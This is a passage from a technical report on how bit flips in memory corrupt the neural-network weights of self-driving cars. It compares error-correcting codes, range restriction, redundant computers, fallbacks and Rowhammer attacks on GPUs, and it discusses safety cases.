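2. **Encode.** A Reed–Solomon code calculates four 4-bit check symbols from the eight labels. The controller stores the original data and these 16 check bits, and discards the labels.
3. **Decode.** On a read, the controller works out the labels again from the data it received. The code can correct up to two wrong labels.
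4. **Replace.** If a label was wrong, the controller replaces the value with a fixed representative of the correct range. It passes on all other values unchanged.

Sixteen check bits are enough even when all 64 bits of two 32-bit values are wrong, because the code restores only two short labels. An error that leaves a value within its range doesn't count towards the two-value limit.

With 16-bit values, each label has to be shorter. One of the range tables for bfloat16 has only four entries:

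| Size of the value | Representative |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 or more | 8 |

If the weight of 0.05 turns into 1.7 × 10³⁷, its label changes from the lowest range to the highest. The decoder restores the label, and the network gets 0.5. That is ten times the correct weight, but it no longer dominates every sum. If the weight turns into 0.8, it stays in the lowest range and RangeGuard does not correct it. The table is based only on exponents, so a change of sign also goes uncorrected.

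Ko and colleagues chose these ranges to cover values up to about 12, which is far larger than most weights. For a weight of 0.05, zero would be a better replacement than 0.5. The design allows separate tables for weights and activations. A variant that repairs only one 32-bit region per block has room for finer ranges.

The next table compares both variants against a memory that corrects 16-bit symbols on the chip and uses a CRC in the controller. "Bounded" means RangeGuard brought every value back into its correct range.

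| Fault in a 256-bit block | Symbol code and CRC | RangeGuard, one region | RangeGuard, two regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong bit | repaired exactly | bounded | bounded |
| 16 neighbouring bits scrambled | repaired exactly | bounded | bounded |
| 32 neighbouring bits scrambled | over 99.99% reported, not repaired | bounded | bounded |
| One wrong bit and 32 scrambled bits | over 99.99% reported, not repaired | 75% bounded, 25% reported | bounded |
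| All bits scrambled | 99.998% reported | 99.998% reported | 99.998% reported |

RangeGuard's figure of 0.002% in the last row looks too low. A code that repairs any two of 12 symbols uses 15,031 of its 65,536 syndromes for valid words and repairs, so if a fault makes the labels effectively random, the decoder should accept about 23% of these blocks. The lower figure would fit a decoder that only detects errors. The reason for the difference is unclear. If this simple count is right, the two-region variant repairs more errors but also lets through more silent corruption, as other symbol codes do.

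In the accuracy tests, more than half of the injected faults scrambled 32 bits. ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to their normal accuracy up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷, and Llama-3.2-1B up to 10⁻⁶. Without protection, accuracy fell sharply at rates 10 to 10,000 times lower. A car could plausibly reach these higher rates, because at 10⁻⁷ OpenPilot's convolution weights would have about 19 wrong bits, which one or two large faults could cause.

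The tests used bfloat16 networks and a model of GPU memory, so they don't show how well RangeGuard works with INT8 weights or LPDDR. They also didn't include addressing errors. If the memory returned the wrong row, that row's check bits would match its own labels, so RangeGuard would accept it. It would also accept an all-zero block if the range that contains zero has the label 0, because the code is linear.

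A carmaker can't add RangeGuard to an existing computer, because the memory controller needs new circuits. The operating system also has to mark which regions of memory hold which kind of number, so that program code and other data that must stay exact still get an ordinary error-correcting code. The overhead is otherwise small. The larger variant needs circuitry equivalent to about 22,000 simple logic gates, and a simulated GPU ran 0.008% slower. GPU memory already has the 16 check bits, but in LPDDR memory they would take up about 6% of the capacity.

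RangeGuard and a periodic check could work well together. RangeGuard limits the damage by acting before the network uses the value. The periodic check finds errors that stay within a range or come from the wrong row, and restores the exact weights from flash.

### Do production cars use any of these methods?

The papers on RADAR, MILR and RangeGuard don't mention a production vehicle that uses these methods. Their results come from simulations or, in MILR's case, from a desktop computer. RangeGuard would have to be built into a new processor before any car could use it. Aspis and Structural Coding are software, and Asgari Khoshouyeh and colleagues have published their code, so a carmaker could try these two sooner.

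A plain checksum over constant data is much simpler than any of these methods, and a carmaker could use one without publishing anything about it. The carmaker would still have to show that the check runs often enough, reads the same data as the accelerator, and doesn't damage correct weights during a repair.

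## Do redundant computers and driving-level checks catch what is left?

Before a neural network's output affects how the car drives, other software usually combines it with earlier frames and other sensors, plans a path, and smooths the commands for steering, throttle and brakes. These steps absorb most errors that last for a single frame. They are less reliable against a wrong weight in DRAM, which can cause the same error in frame after frame. A second computer can reveal such an error if it has its own copy of the weights, but the car still needs a safe way to react.

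### How a car absorbs a brief error

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, in simulators. With DriveAV, they flipped one or two bits in the result of a single GPU instruction, 800 times in each of three motorway scenarios. About 1.9% of these faults silently changed a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, but none caused a hazard, which the study defined as the car coming within 1 m of an obstacle or straying more than 0.8 m from the middle of its lane.

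One reason is that such systems process new data 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct result soon replaces a wrong one. Another is that a Kalman filter smooths the measurements by blending each new one with a prediction from earlier ones, and a controller prevents sudden changes in the commands. Many errors also occur when nothing is close enough to hit. Saxena (2021), in an NVIDIA presentation, argues that detection has to be perfect for traffic lights and for objects in or around the planned path, while distant objects outside the path don't matter.

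A single bad frame can still cause a collision at the wrong moment. To find such moments, Jha and colleagues corrupted the outputs of Apollo's software modules, for example by removing an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum. With 41 types of error and 2,400 frames, each scenario had 98,400 possible faults, and simulating them all would have taken 615 days. They used a statistical model to predict how each fault would change the car's motion, and calculated a safety margin:

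δ = distance to the nearest obstacle or lane boundary − stopping distance.

The search looked for faults that would reduce a positive margin to zero or less. In four hours it found 561 such faults across three scenarios, and 82% of them caused a hazard in the simulator. The hazardous faults were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 frames, such as those when the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake.

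The search never selected the object class from the camera alone for corruption, but it often selected the class calculated from several sensors. This is encouraging because another sensor can correct an error caused by a weight fault in a camera network before the car acts on it. But radar can't detect the color of a traffic light, and many driving systems depend mainly on cameras.

### Does this still work when the weight stays wrong?

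The DriveAV result doesn't cover wrong weights in DRAM. Jha and colleagues assumed that SEC-DED protects the memory, so they injected only brief faults in the GPU's calculations.

A filter protects less against an error the longer the error lasts. Suppose a filter moves its estimate of the distance to the car ahead 20% of the way towards each new measurement, and an error makes measurements 10 m too long. If the error lasts one frame, it shifts the estimate by 2 m, and the shift shrinks over the next correct frames. If it persists, the estimate is 8.9 m too long after 10 frames and 9.6 m too long after 15 frames (half a second at 30 frames per second), by which time the filter provides almost no protection.

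Requiring several detections in a row has the same weakness. If ghost objects appeared in 5% of frames at random, the chance of three in a row would be about 0.01%. If a wrong weight causes them, a ghost in one frame makes one in the next very likely, so the chance could be close to 5%.

Jha and colleagues also corrupted module outputs for 10 to 100 consecutive frames. When they chose the values at random, the cars stayed safe but had smaller safety margins. In Apollo, the largest distance from the middle of the lane rose from 0.34 m to 0.7 m. When they forced the same wrong value in every frame, some runs became hazardous, although the same kinds of error had caused no hazards in randomly chosen single frames. A wrong weight is probably more like the repeated value, because it tends to push the output in the same direction while the scene stays similar.

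For longer errors, the outcome still depends on when the error occurs. In one DriveAV run, the car braked to make up for 30 frames of wrong throttle commands, or four seconds at the simulator's 7.5 frames per second. In another test, maximum throttle for the same length of time came too late for the car to stop.

In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) compared brief and permanent GPU faults in Sensorimotor, a research system that drives with three cameras. They counted a run as dangerous if the car crashed or left its normal path by at least 2 m. Schmedding and colleagues tested faults in the weights of OpenPilot and Learning by Cheating, and kept the wrong weight in place for the whole drive. The table compares the main results, all from simulators.

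| Study | Driving software | Fault | Runs | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, 2019 | DriveAV | one wrong GPU result | 2,400 | 0% |
| Jha and colleagues, 2019 | Apollo | one wrong module output, chosen by the search | 561 | 82% |
| Jha and colleagues, 2022 | Sensorimotor | one wrong GPU result | 1,500 | 0.4% |
| Jha and colleagues, 2022 | Sensorimotor | every result of one type of GPU instruction | 1,539 | 2.0% |
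| Schmedding and colleagues | OpenPilot | two flipped bits in a random weight | 1,000 | 2.6% |
| Schmedding and colleagues | Learning by Cheating | two flipped bits in a random weight | 1,000 | 5.9% |

Lasting faults caused more hazards than brief ones, but the results are hard to compare because the systems use different sensors and the studies define hazards differently. Sensorimotor's permanent faults also corrupted far more calculations in each frame than its brief faults did. A better experiment, which none of these studies ran, would put the same wrong weight into the same software for one frame and then for a whole drive.

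Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, ran driving software on embedded computers, NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier or Orin, while a simulator supplied the traffic and camera images. They injected one, three or five bit-flip faults into perception, planning or control. Faults in control did the most harm and faults in perception the least. This fits the idea that later steps absorb perception errors, but the study flipped bits in processor registers, so it doesn't test whether those steps can absorb the errors from a weight that stays wrong.

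### Which errors do plausibility checks miss?

A plausibility check flags outputs that make no physical or logical sense, such as a path the car couldn't steer. OpenPilot has several of these checks and returns control to the driver when an output fails one. Schmedding and colleagues recorded how often OpenPilot handed back control.

| Weights with two flipped bits | Hazard | Driver had to take over | Planner found no feasible solution | Accident |
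|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random weights | 2.6% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 0.1% |
| 500 most important | 10.8% | 21.0% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| 50 most important | 22.7% | 18.3% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

When faults were in randomly chosen weights, the network's output was often so wrong that the planner could find no solution, and OpenPilot gave up control. When faults were in the most important weights, this happened much less often, and hazards became more frequent. The checks therefore seem best at catching absurd outputs, and more likely to miss a plausible path that leads out of the lane.

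OpenPilot handed over control in 21.4% of the cases with random weights, which is surprisingly often. In the classifier tests by Geissler and colleagues, flips in the highest exponent bit caused nearly all the wrong labels, but only about 6% of random double flips in a 32-bit weight hit that bit. Other bits must therefore matter too, and a classifier test may underestimate how often a wrong weight interrupts driving.

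Schmedding and colleagues attribute OpenPilot's low accident rate to the handovers to the driver. Learning by Cheating has neither safety checks nor a driver to take over, and every hazard in its tests ended in an accident. The hazards typically began one to two seconds into the drive.

Adding Ranger to Learning by Cheating helped only in some layers. In case studies of four wrong weights, it cut the accident rate from 100% to 0% for the weights in layers 10 and 30. For the weight in layer 37, the rate stayed at 100%, and for the one in layer 38 it fell only from 85% to 78%. These last layers produce the points that the car follows, so a clipped value there leads almost directly to a wrong path.

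A check can also use a different network, such as the separate one in DriveAV that finds the drivable space on the road. Jha and colleagues credit this network with helping to keep the car safe when they removed obstacles or lane markings from the main results. Its task is simpler than the object detector's because it doesn't have to distinguish a lorry from a pedestrian.

### Which redundant parts fail together?

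In lockstep, the closest form of duplication, two processor cores run the same instructions on the same inputs, and a circuit compares their results. All About Circuits describes it as a way to detect and correct errors in real time in vehicle microcontrollers. Lockstep catches faults in the cores, but not in the weights they receive from memory. If the memory delivers a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.05, both cores multiply by 0.8 and their results agree.

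Even a fault in the processor can affect both cores equally. *SafeDM* gives the example of a voltage drop that hits two cores while they are in the same state. It proposes a circuit that measures how much the cores' data and instructions differ, so that such a failure can't go unnoticed.

The next table shows what happens in different designs when one memory chip returns wrong weights. It is based on how the designs work, not on tests.

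| Design | What the two channels share | Effect of the wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep cores | memory, weights, network | both results are wrong and agree |
| Two programs that use one copy of the weights | memory, weights, network | both results are wrong in a similar way |
| Two programs with separate copies on one computer | memory chips, weight file, network | results can differ, unless the fault hits both copies |
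| Two computers with separate memory | weight file, network | results can differ |
| Two computers with different networks and sensors | possibly power, cooling and the final controller | results can differ |

Feeding two accelerators from the same memory data stream saves bandwidth, but it can remove the benefit of the second accelerator because both receive the same wrong weights.

Separate memory doesn't help if the weight file was already wrong when the carmaker copied it to both computers. Running a different network on each computer avoids this problem and reduces the chance that both overlook the same cyclist. *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025) names bit flips in the weights as a threat to perception and calls this kind of diversity promising. However, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous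 Road vehicleS* (2020) warns against assuming that diverse systems fail independently, and recommends measuring how often they fail together.

Shared causes can account for most of the remaining risk. Suppose two computers each have 400 FIT of silent memory errors. The chance that both develop one in the same hour by coincidence is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³, or 0.00016 FIT. If 1% of the faults affect both computers, for example through a shared power supply, the rate of simultaneous errors is 4 FIT.

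Public descriptions of vehicle computers cover the hardware in more detail than how the software uses it. The two independent computers on Tesla's board would allow the fourth design in the table. According to Jha and colleagues, NVIDIA's AGX Pegasus, the intended platform for DriveAV, has two Xavier main chips and two separate GPUs, but they ran their tests on a development computer. Neither list of parts shows whether the second half of the hardware runs the same network, runs a different one or takes over some of the work. The duplicated cores in the ASIL D processor that Matsubara and colleagues described can't detect a wrong weight if both read it from the same memory.

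### Comparing two driving programs

Jha and colleagues designed DiverseAV as a cheaper alternative to a second computer. It runs two copies of the driving software on one processor and gives them alternate camera frames. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so the two copies should give similar commands. If the camera records 40 frames a second, each copy still processes 20 of them.

To set the alarm thresholds, the researchers recorded the largest normal difference between the commands at various speeds and accelerations, and did the same for turning movements. During a drive, DiverseAV averages the difference over a few frames and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold. The table compares DiverseAV with two alternatives. Recall is the share of dangerous faults that raised an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that came from dangerous faults.

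| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One program, compared with its own previous commands | 52% | 17% |
| Two programs on separate processors, same frames | 84% | 18% |
| DiverseAV | 87% | 87% |

The alarms counted as false under full duplication still came from real faults, so its low precision is less serious than it sounds. A carmaker might want to know about a wrong weight that is harmless now before the car reaches a scene where it does harm. But if every alarm stops the car, low precision means many unnecessary stops.

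Jha and colleagues estimated the chance of a missed hazard at about 0.001 per injected fault, but most of those faults were harmless. Diagnostic coverage counts only the dangerous ones, and DiverseAV missed about 13% of them. That figure is uncertain because there were only 37 dangerous runs.

DiverseAV raised no alarms in 150 fault-free runs of 30 to 60 seconds. That is at most two and a half hours of driving, too little to rule out an average of one false alarm per hour.

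The tests also excluded faults in main memory. DiverseAV uses twice as much memory as a single program because each of its two copies keeps its own data. If that data includes the weights, a soft error in one copy's weights should cause a lasting disagreement, giving the comparison many chances to detect it. If the copies shared weights to save memory, a wrong weight would probably cause similar mistakes in both, because they process nearly identical frames.

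A disagreement between two programs doesn't show which is right. The car needs a third result, or evidence such as an ECC report or a failed weight checksum, before it can safely switch to one of them.

### What happens after a reported error?

Reported failures were more common than silent ones in these experiments. In DriveAV, 7.35% of the GPU faults crashed or froze the driving software, nearly four times the share that silently changed a command. In the DiverseAV tests, 8% of brief GPU faults and 16% of permanent ones caused a crash or freeze, as did 41% of brief faults and 73% of permanent ones in the main processor.

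Both studies assume that a backup system would then take over, but neither simulated one. The 0% for DriveAV therefore doesn't show what would happen in the roughly 176 runs where the software stopped.

A memory error that ECC detects but can't correct normally stops the program too. *Aspis* calls this inadvisable for safety-critical applications. The next table shows how far a car moving at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) travels during different responses. The reload, restart and braking figures are assumptions, not measurements from a vehicle.

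| Response | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Reload one 4 KB block of weights | 0.001 s | 3 cm |
| Reload 300 MB of weights at 1 GB/s | 0.3 s | 10 m |
| Restart all the driving software | 10 s | 335 m |
| Brake hard to a standstill (8 m/s²) | 4.2 s | 70 m |
| Brake gently to a standstill (3 m/s²) | 11 s | 187 m |

If the computer has identified which block is wrong, it can reload that block between two frames, and the car may not need a fallback. Reloading all the weights is probably tolerable if another part of the computer keeps following the last planned path. A complete restart is not tolerable, because if the steering stays straight as the car enters a bend with a radius of 700 m, the car drifts 0.8 m sideways in one second and 3.2 m in two.

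If a broken memory chip makes the error return after each reload, the computer may have to give up the affected function.

The software could discard any result that depends on a reported error and skip that camera frame. Yuan and Kurdahi give results for dropped camera frames on the same hardware platform. With 1% of frames missing, the driving software completed 99.6% of car-following runs and 97.1% of overtaking runs. With 10% missing, it completed 94.2% of car-following runs but only 54.6% of overtaking runs. Skipping frames is reasonable for an occasional error, but a lasting fault could make the computer discard every frame.

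After a fault, the car can switch to a second computer. That computer has to be running already, with an up-to-date list of nearby objects, because starting it after the fault would take too long. It also needs its own memory and a way to control the brakes and steering if the main computer fails. After the switch, the car no longer has a backup, so it should end the journey soon.

After an alarm, the car can hand over to the driver or stop. Jha and colleagues report that DiverseAV usually raised the alarm well over a second before a collision. They conclude that this leaves enough time to react, citing a human braking reaction time of 0.82 seconds. It may be enough to start braking, but stopping from motorway speed takes several seconds more, and a driver who isn't watching the road will need longer to respond.

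A self-driving car has to stop by itself. Even a simple fallback should be able to steer along a recently checked path while braking. At motorway speed, the stored path must be at least 70 m long. Stopping in a live lane is still dangerous because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, and reaching the hard shoulder requires working perception.

A stronger error-correcting code makes this more important, because it turns silent errors into reported ones. In the first scenario of the LPDDR4 fault tree by Steiner and colleagues, a code that caught all the larger multi-bit errors, wrong rows and all-zero reads would raise the rate of reported errors from 87 to about 518 FIT. The number of cars with a reported error during their lifetime would rise from 830 to about 4,900 per million.

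The fault tree assumes that the fallback always works. If it failed in only 1% of cases, about 5 FIT of dangerous failures would remain, which is half of the ASIL D limit for the whole system. Without any fallback, a system with almost perfect calculated error detection could still lose control at speed whenever it reported an error.

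## What if someone causes the bit flips on purpose?

Failure-rate calculations don't apply to deliberate faults, because they assume that memory faults are rare and strike regardless of what a cell holds or what the car is doing. The (272,256) code misses about 0.42% of large random errors, which would leave only 1.4 FIT in the first LPDDR4 scenario. But an attacker who can produce such errors at will needs only about 240 attempts on average to get one past the code. The attacker can also aim at a particular weight, repeat a flip that worked, and wait until the car reaches a bend.

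How often someone causes bit flips on purpose depends on who wants to attack and whether they can get in, so no reliability handbook can give a rate for it. Carmakers deal with attacks under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, in which engineers rate how feasible an attack is.

The best-known method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of DRAM so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose charge and flip. The program doesn't need permission to write to the rows it changes. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports that in earlier laboratory tests, causing a flip took 139,000 accesses in DDR3, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4. LPDDR4, the closest of the three to a car's memory, was the easiest to disturb.

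### Why ECC stopped the first GPU attacks

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. University of Toronto researchers tested it with ECC off on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, a type of DRAM made for graphics. They found eight single-bit flips in four banks (sections of a memory chip that work independently).

In an attack reported by Lin and colleagues, flipping the highest exponent bit of a single FP16 weight lowered the accuracy of each of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points, to below 1%. The attack assumes that the attacker and victim share the GPU, and that the attacker can get the victim's weights placed over a vulnerable memory cell.

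NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC, which would have corrected all eight flips. On the A6000, ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by 6.25%. NVIDIA also said that the risk depends on the memory chip, the platform and its settings (The Hacker News, 2025). In its response, *GPUHammer*, AMD likewise pointed to the ECC in its GDDR6 products, which would correct or report the flips.

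The Toronto group published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, they counted 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. These included 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. The group assumes each ECC codeword covers 16 bytes of data, so these are the errors they would expect SEC-DED to report or miss.

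The number of flips alone can explain most of the double flips. If n flips fall at random on N words, about n²/(2N) pairs share a word. The third column of the table, which is not from the researchers' paper, applies this formula to the flips per bank that they measured.

| Card | Flips per bank | Double flips expected in four banks | Double flips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 4,548 | 10 | 13 |
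| A4500 | 4,689 | 10 | 15 |
| A5000 | 23,597 | 266 | 306 |
| A6000 | 14,311 | 49 | 53 |

The flips therefore seem to be spread almost at random, and the number of words with two flips grows with the square of the total number of flips. This also explains why ECC worked so well against earlier attacks. GDDRHammer caused the most flips of those attacks, about 95 per bank on an A6000. By the same formula, the entire card would have only about 0.2 words with two flips. GPUThor causes about 150 times as many flips, and so about 23,000 times as many words with two flips.

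This may also settle a disagreement about GDDRHammer. Sims writes in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC can only slow that attack, while the GPUThor paper states that ECC stopped all earlier GPU attacks. With an expected 0.2 double flips per card, ECC would correct every error on most cards, but perhaps not all.

### What happened with ECC switched on?

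The researchers could test ECC only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them enable it. The paper doesn't support the claims in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* that the 387 double flips occurred with ECC on and that the attacks succeeded on all four cards.

On the A6000, attacking four banks caused 94 uncorrectable errors that ECC reported and one silent error. The average of about one uncorrectable error an hour equals about a billion FIT, compared with the 4 FIT that a car's memory is allowed to contribute at ASIL B. The comparison applies only during an attack, but it shows that a low natural fault rate does little to protect against one.

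In the silent case, three bits flipped in one codeword. The decoder treated them as a single-bit error, flipped a fourth bit and counted the error as corrected.

Lin and colleagues used this error to give a program without special rights full control of the host computer. They targeted the page tables, which determine what memory each program may access, rather than a neural network. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

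An attacker could also exploit 26 of the 94 reported errors. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver stopped its programs, and a program could use the corrupted data during that time. This version of the attack worked only with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

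Ten milliseconds is short compared with the half second that Qutub and colleagues estimated for reacting to ghost objects. A car could probably tolerate such a delay after a natural fault if it discarded the affected result. But the delay is long enough for an attacker who needs less than a millisecond, and a safety analysis that counts every reported error as safe would miss that risk.

Even without a takeover, the attacker could keep stopping the computer. On these cards, one uncorrectable error ends all programs on the GPU, which then needs a reset. The card normally replaces a damaged row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. After 18 hours, the A6000 reported that it had run out of spares. In a car, each of these errors could force a handover or a stop.

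### The code itself is a guess

NVIDIA doesn't publish its error-correcting code. Earlier research suggested that the GPU stores two check bytes for every 32 data bytes. The Toronto group saw the A6000 correct two flips at once within 32 bytes, and inferred that it uses two separate SEC-DED codes, each with one check byte for 16 data bytes.

This can't be quite right, because a code with eight check bits can guarantee SEC-DED for at most 120 data bits, and 16 bytes are 128 bits. Like the on-die codes in LPDDR4, a code of that size miscorrects some double errors as if they were single ones. The version that Steiner and colleagues used does this for about 17% of double errors. At that rate, the 94 reported errors should have come with about 19 silent ones, but the researchers found only one, with three flipped bits. The real code probably has a different structure.

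The counts of 387 and two multi-bit flips on the cards without ECC depend on this guess, because other combinations of flips would get past ECC if the codewords are larger or arranged differently. The A6000 experiment doesn't depend on it, because the errors and the takeover happened with NVIDIA's actual error-correcting code.

### NVIDIA's reply to GPUThor

NVIDIA issued a new security notice on 21 August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that runs shared computing for researchers, the notice recommends keeping ECC on, using the IOMMU to isolate the GPU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares a GPU. NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products for customers who need higher assurance. OSG adds that ECC alone isn't a complete defence and that a driver update can't fully fix the problem.

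NVIDIA also pointed out that the same attack patterns caused no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested, according to CyberInsider. The researchers likewise found no flips on several other cards, including some newer ones with GDDR6, but they caution that a more sophisticated attack might cause them. They plan to release their code on 15 November 2026.

### Server memory, LPDDR and embedded computers

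Attackers have also defeated ECC in memory other than GPU memory. Lin and colleagues cite successful attacks on DDR3 and DDR4 modules with ECC, including one from a 2025 study of DDR4 servers by Kamadan, Wang and colleagues. They also cite two attacks that caused flips in DDR5 despite its on-die ECC.

For LPDDR, the researchers cite attacks from 2018 and 2022. The 2018 attack is particularly relevant to cars because it used a GPU that was built into an ARM processor and shared its LPDDR, as in many vehicle computers. In their brief account, the researchers don't say whether a second error-correcting code in the memory controller was active. The attacks therefore show that Rowhammer can flip bits in LPDDR, but not how often such flips would get past inline ECC in a car.

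NVIDIA's 2025 advice to enable ECC also covered Jetson, its family of embedded computers, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Yuan and Kurdahi ran driving software on Jetson boards, so the advice applies to hardware similar to that in cars. But it was a general precaution and doesn't show that anyone caused flips on a Jetson.

### Which cars would give an attacker the chance?

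All the GPU attacks start with the attacker running their own program on the machine. If a driving computer has its own DRAM and runs only software signed by the carmaker, an attacker can't easily get such a program onto it. An intruder who finds a way may not need Rowhammer, because they might be able to replace the weights or send false steering commands directly. Rowhammer would mainly help an intruder who controls a program with few permissions and wants control of the whole computer.

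The risk is greater if one chip runs both the driving software and the entertainment system, as NVIDIA has promoted Drive Thor as able to do. If owners can install apps or open web pages, that chip runs code from outsiders. Researchers have launched Rowhammer attacks from inside web browsers.

Carmakers can separate the two sides with a hypervisor, software that gives each side its own range of memory addresses. This alone doesn't stop Rowhammer, because the attacking program disturbs cells in the other side's rows while accessing only its own addresses. Whether it can do so depends on where each side's data are in the chip. The table is based on how Rowhammer works, not on tests on cars.

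| Design | Could an entertainment app flip bits in the driving network's weights? |
|---|---|
| Separate computers with separate DRAM | No |
| One processor, with separate memory chips for each side | No, unless the app first breaks into the driving side |
| Shared memory chips, with the two sides' data in distant rows | Unlikely, if the software knows the chip's physical layout |
| Shared memory chips, with neighbouring rows | Yes, if the chip is susceptible and the flips get past ECC |

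Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor involved a vehicle computer, and GPUThor's overview of earlier attacks doesn't mention one. It is unclear whether anyone has demonstrated Rowhammer on a car's driving computer. Even if nobody has, that would be weak evidence of safety, because nobody had demonstrated it on a separate graphics card until 2025.

An attacker would also face practical obstacles in a car. The vulnerable cells differ from chip to chip, so the malicious program would have to search each car's memory rather than reuse a list of flips from another car. Preparation took four days on the A6000, much longer than a typical drive. But a popular app could search thousands of cars at once, and it would need to succeed in only a few.

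### What do newer refresh features change?

DRAM makers have tried to prevent Rowhammer since DDR4 by refreshing the neighbours of heavily used rows, but attackers have repeatedly got around this protection. Newer standards add refresh management, which gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when activity is high. They also add per-row activation counting (PRAC), which tracks how often each row is activated, so the chip doesn't have to estimate which rows are under attack.

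These features help ECC by reducing the number of flips. If the number of double flips grows with the square of the total number of flips, preventing 90% of all flips prevents about 99% of double flips.

A feature in a standard protects a car only if the memory and its controller both use it. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that had adopted refresh management or PRAC. Sims reports that processors with DDR5 controllers had not yet implemented refresh management, although the standard includes it. The GPUThor paper suggests that the use of refresh management in some GDDR6X cards may be one reason the attack failed there. JEDEC's LPDDR6 standard includes PRAC, but LPDDR6 will take years to replace the memory in cars already on the road.

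### Would clipping or a weight check help?

Clipping might have weakened the GPUHammer attack on image classifiers, because a flip in the highest exponent bit of an FP16 weight would often push sums out of bounds. But an attacker who knows about the clipping can choose other flips.

The main studies of range restriction don't show how well it would work against deliberate flips. Geissler, Syed, Sun and their colleagues all injected random faults, so their results describe the average flip rather than the worst one. It is unclear whether anyone has tested clipping against flips chosen to stay within the bounds. Li and colleagues ruined ResNet-18 with ten chosen flips that all left valid 8-bit weights, which is some reason for concern in INT8 networks.

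A checksum over the weights is more promising because it can detect wrong values even when they look harmless. The 32-bit CRC used in Ethernet detects every combination of up to three flipped bits in a 4 KB block. To evade it, an attacker would have to cause at least four flips in exactly the right places, and repeat them whenever the program reloads the block. But an attacker who can time the flips could exploit the delay before the check detects them.

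Neither defence covers page tables. If an attacker corrupts one and gains full control of the computer, as in the GPUThor experiment, they can switch off the weight check or bypass the network. Preventing this requires physical separation, memory that resists Rowhammer, or integrity checks on all critical data.

The system could also treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as a warning. At the fault rates in DDR4 servers, most cars would never have a memory fault, so a burst of corrections would indicate a defective chip or an attack. Either is a good reason to restrict the car's functions. Lin and colleagues recommend this monitoring but found that the A6000's counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

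## Can the defences be combined into one safety argument?

A carmaker has to convince an assessor that error-correcting memory, range restriction and the later checks together reduce the risk from random faults to an acceptable level. Engineers do this with a safety case, which breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

Geissler and colleagues built a "prototypical" safety case for range restriction. Their main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors, and three goals support it:

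- **The system detects critical soft errors.** In their tests, nearly every wrong label came with an out-of-bounds value, and a separate check finds infinities and undefined values.
- **It mitigates them.** Restricting the values greatly reduces the number of wrong labels. A fallback or a repeated calculation deals with infinities.
- **It doesn't make errors more severe.** A method could halve the number of wrong labels and still increase the risk if more of the remaining ones turned pedestrians into background.

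They used their traffic-camera test for the third goal. With ten wrong weights and no protection, the network mislabelled 33.1% of the images, and 36% of those mistakes were safety-critical. With clipping, it mislabelled only 4.1%, and 37% of those mistakes were safety-critical, so there were far fewer mistakes but they were about as severe on average. The severity figures depend on a simple scale that scores a mistake 1 if it makes an object seem less vulnerable and 0 otherwise. Mistaking empty road for a pedestrian therefore scores 0, although it could make a car brake hard in front of other traffic.

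The three goals correspond to the terms of a risk formula, which adds up the fault types:

Risk = sum of P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity.

The formula counts a fault as a loss if either detection or mitigation fails. It counts the fault twice if both fail, so it slightly overestimates losses. Geissler and colleagues estimate P(detection) from the share of alarms that came with an error, but the formula needs the share of errors that came with an alarm. Both shares were about 99% for weight faults, so this makes little difference.

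A bigger limitation is that they treat P(failure), the chance that a fault occurs, as a fixed property of the hardware and give no value for it. Their evidence can therefore show that range restriction lowers the risk, but not that the remaining risk is below a limit such as 10 FIT.

### Where the assumptions stop holding

Geissler and colleagues list seven assumptions. The right-hand column compares them with the conditions in a car.

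| Assumption | Limits in a car |
|---|---|
| The network is a trained classifier with protection layers, and its inputs resemble a given dataset | Detectors and driving networks produce boxes and paths, which can be slightly wrong |
| A suitable independent dataset exists for setting the bounds | Rare weather or light may produce larger values |
| The user defines "sufficiently safe" | ISO 26262 sets targets for hardware failures, not for wrong labels |
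| The chance of a soft error is known | Memory manufacturers don't publish it |
| The simulated faults represent real soft errors | The tests flipped one or ten random bits |
| The number format has eight exponent bits | FP16, FP8 and INT8 don't |
| A fallback or a repeated calculation is available | Repeating doesn't help if the stored weight is wrong |

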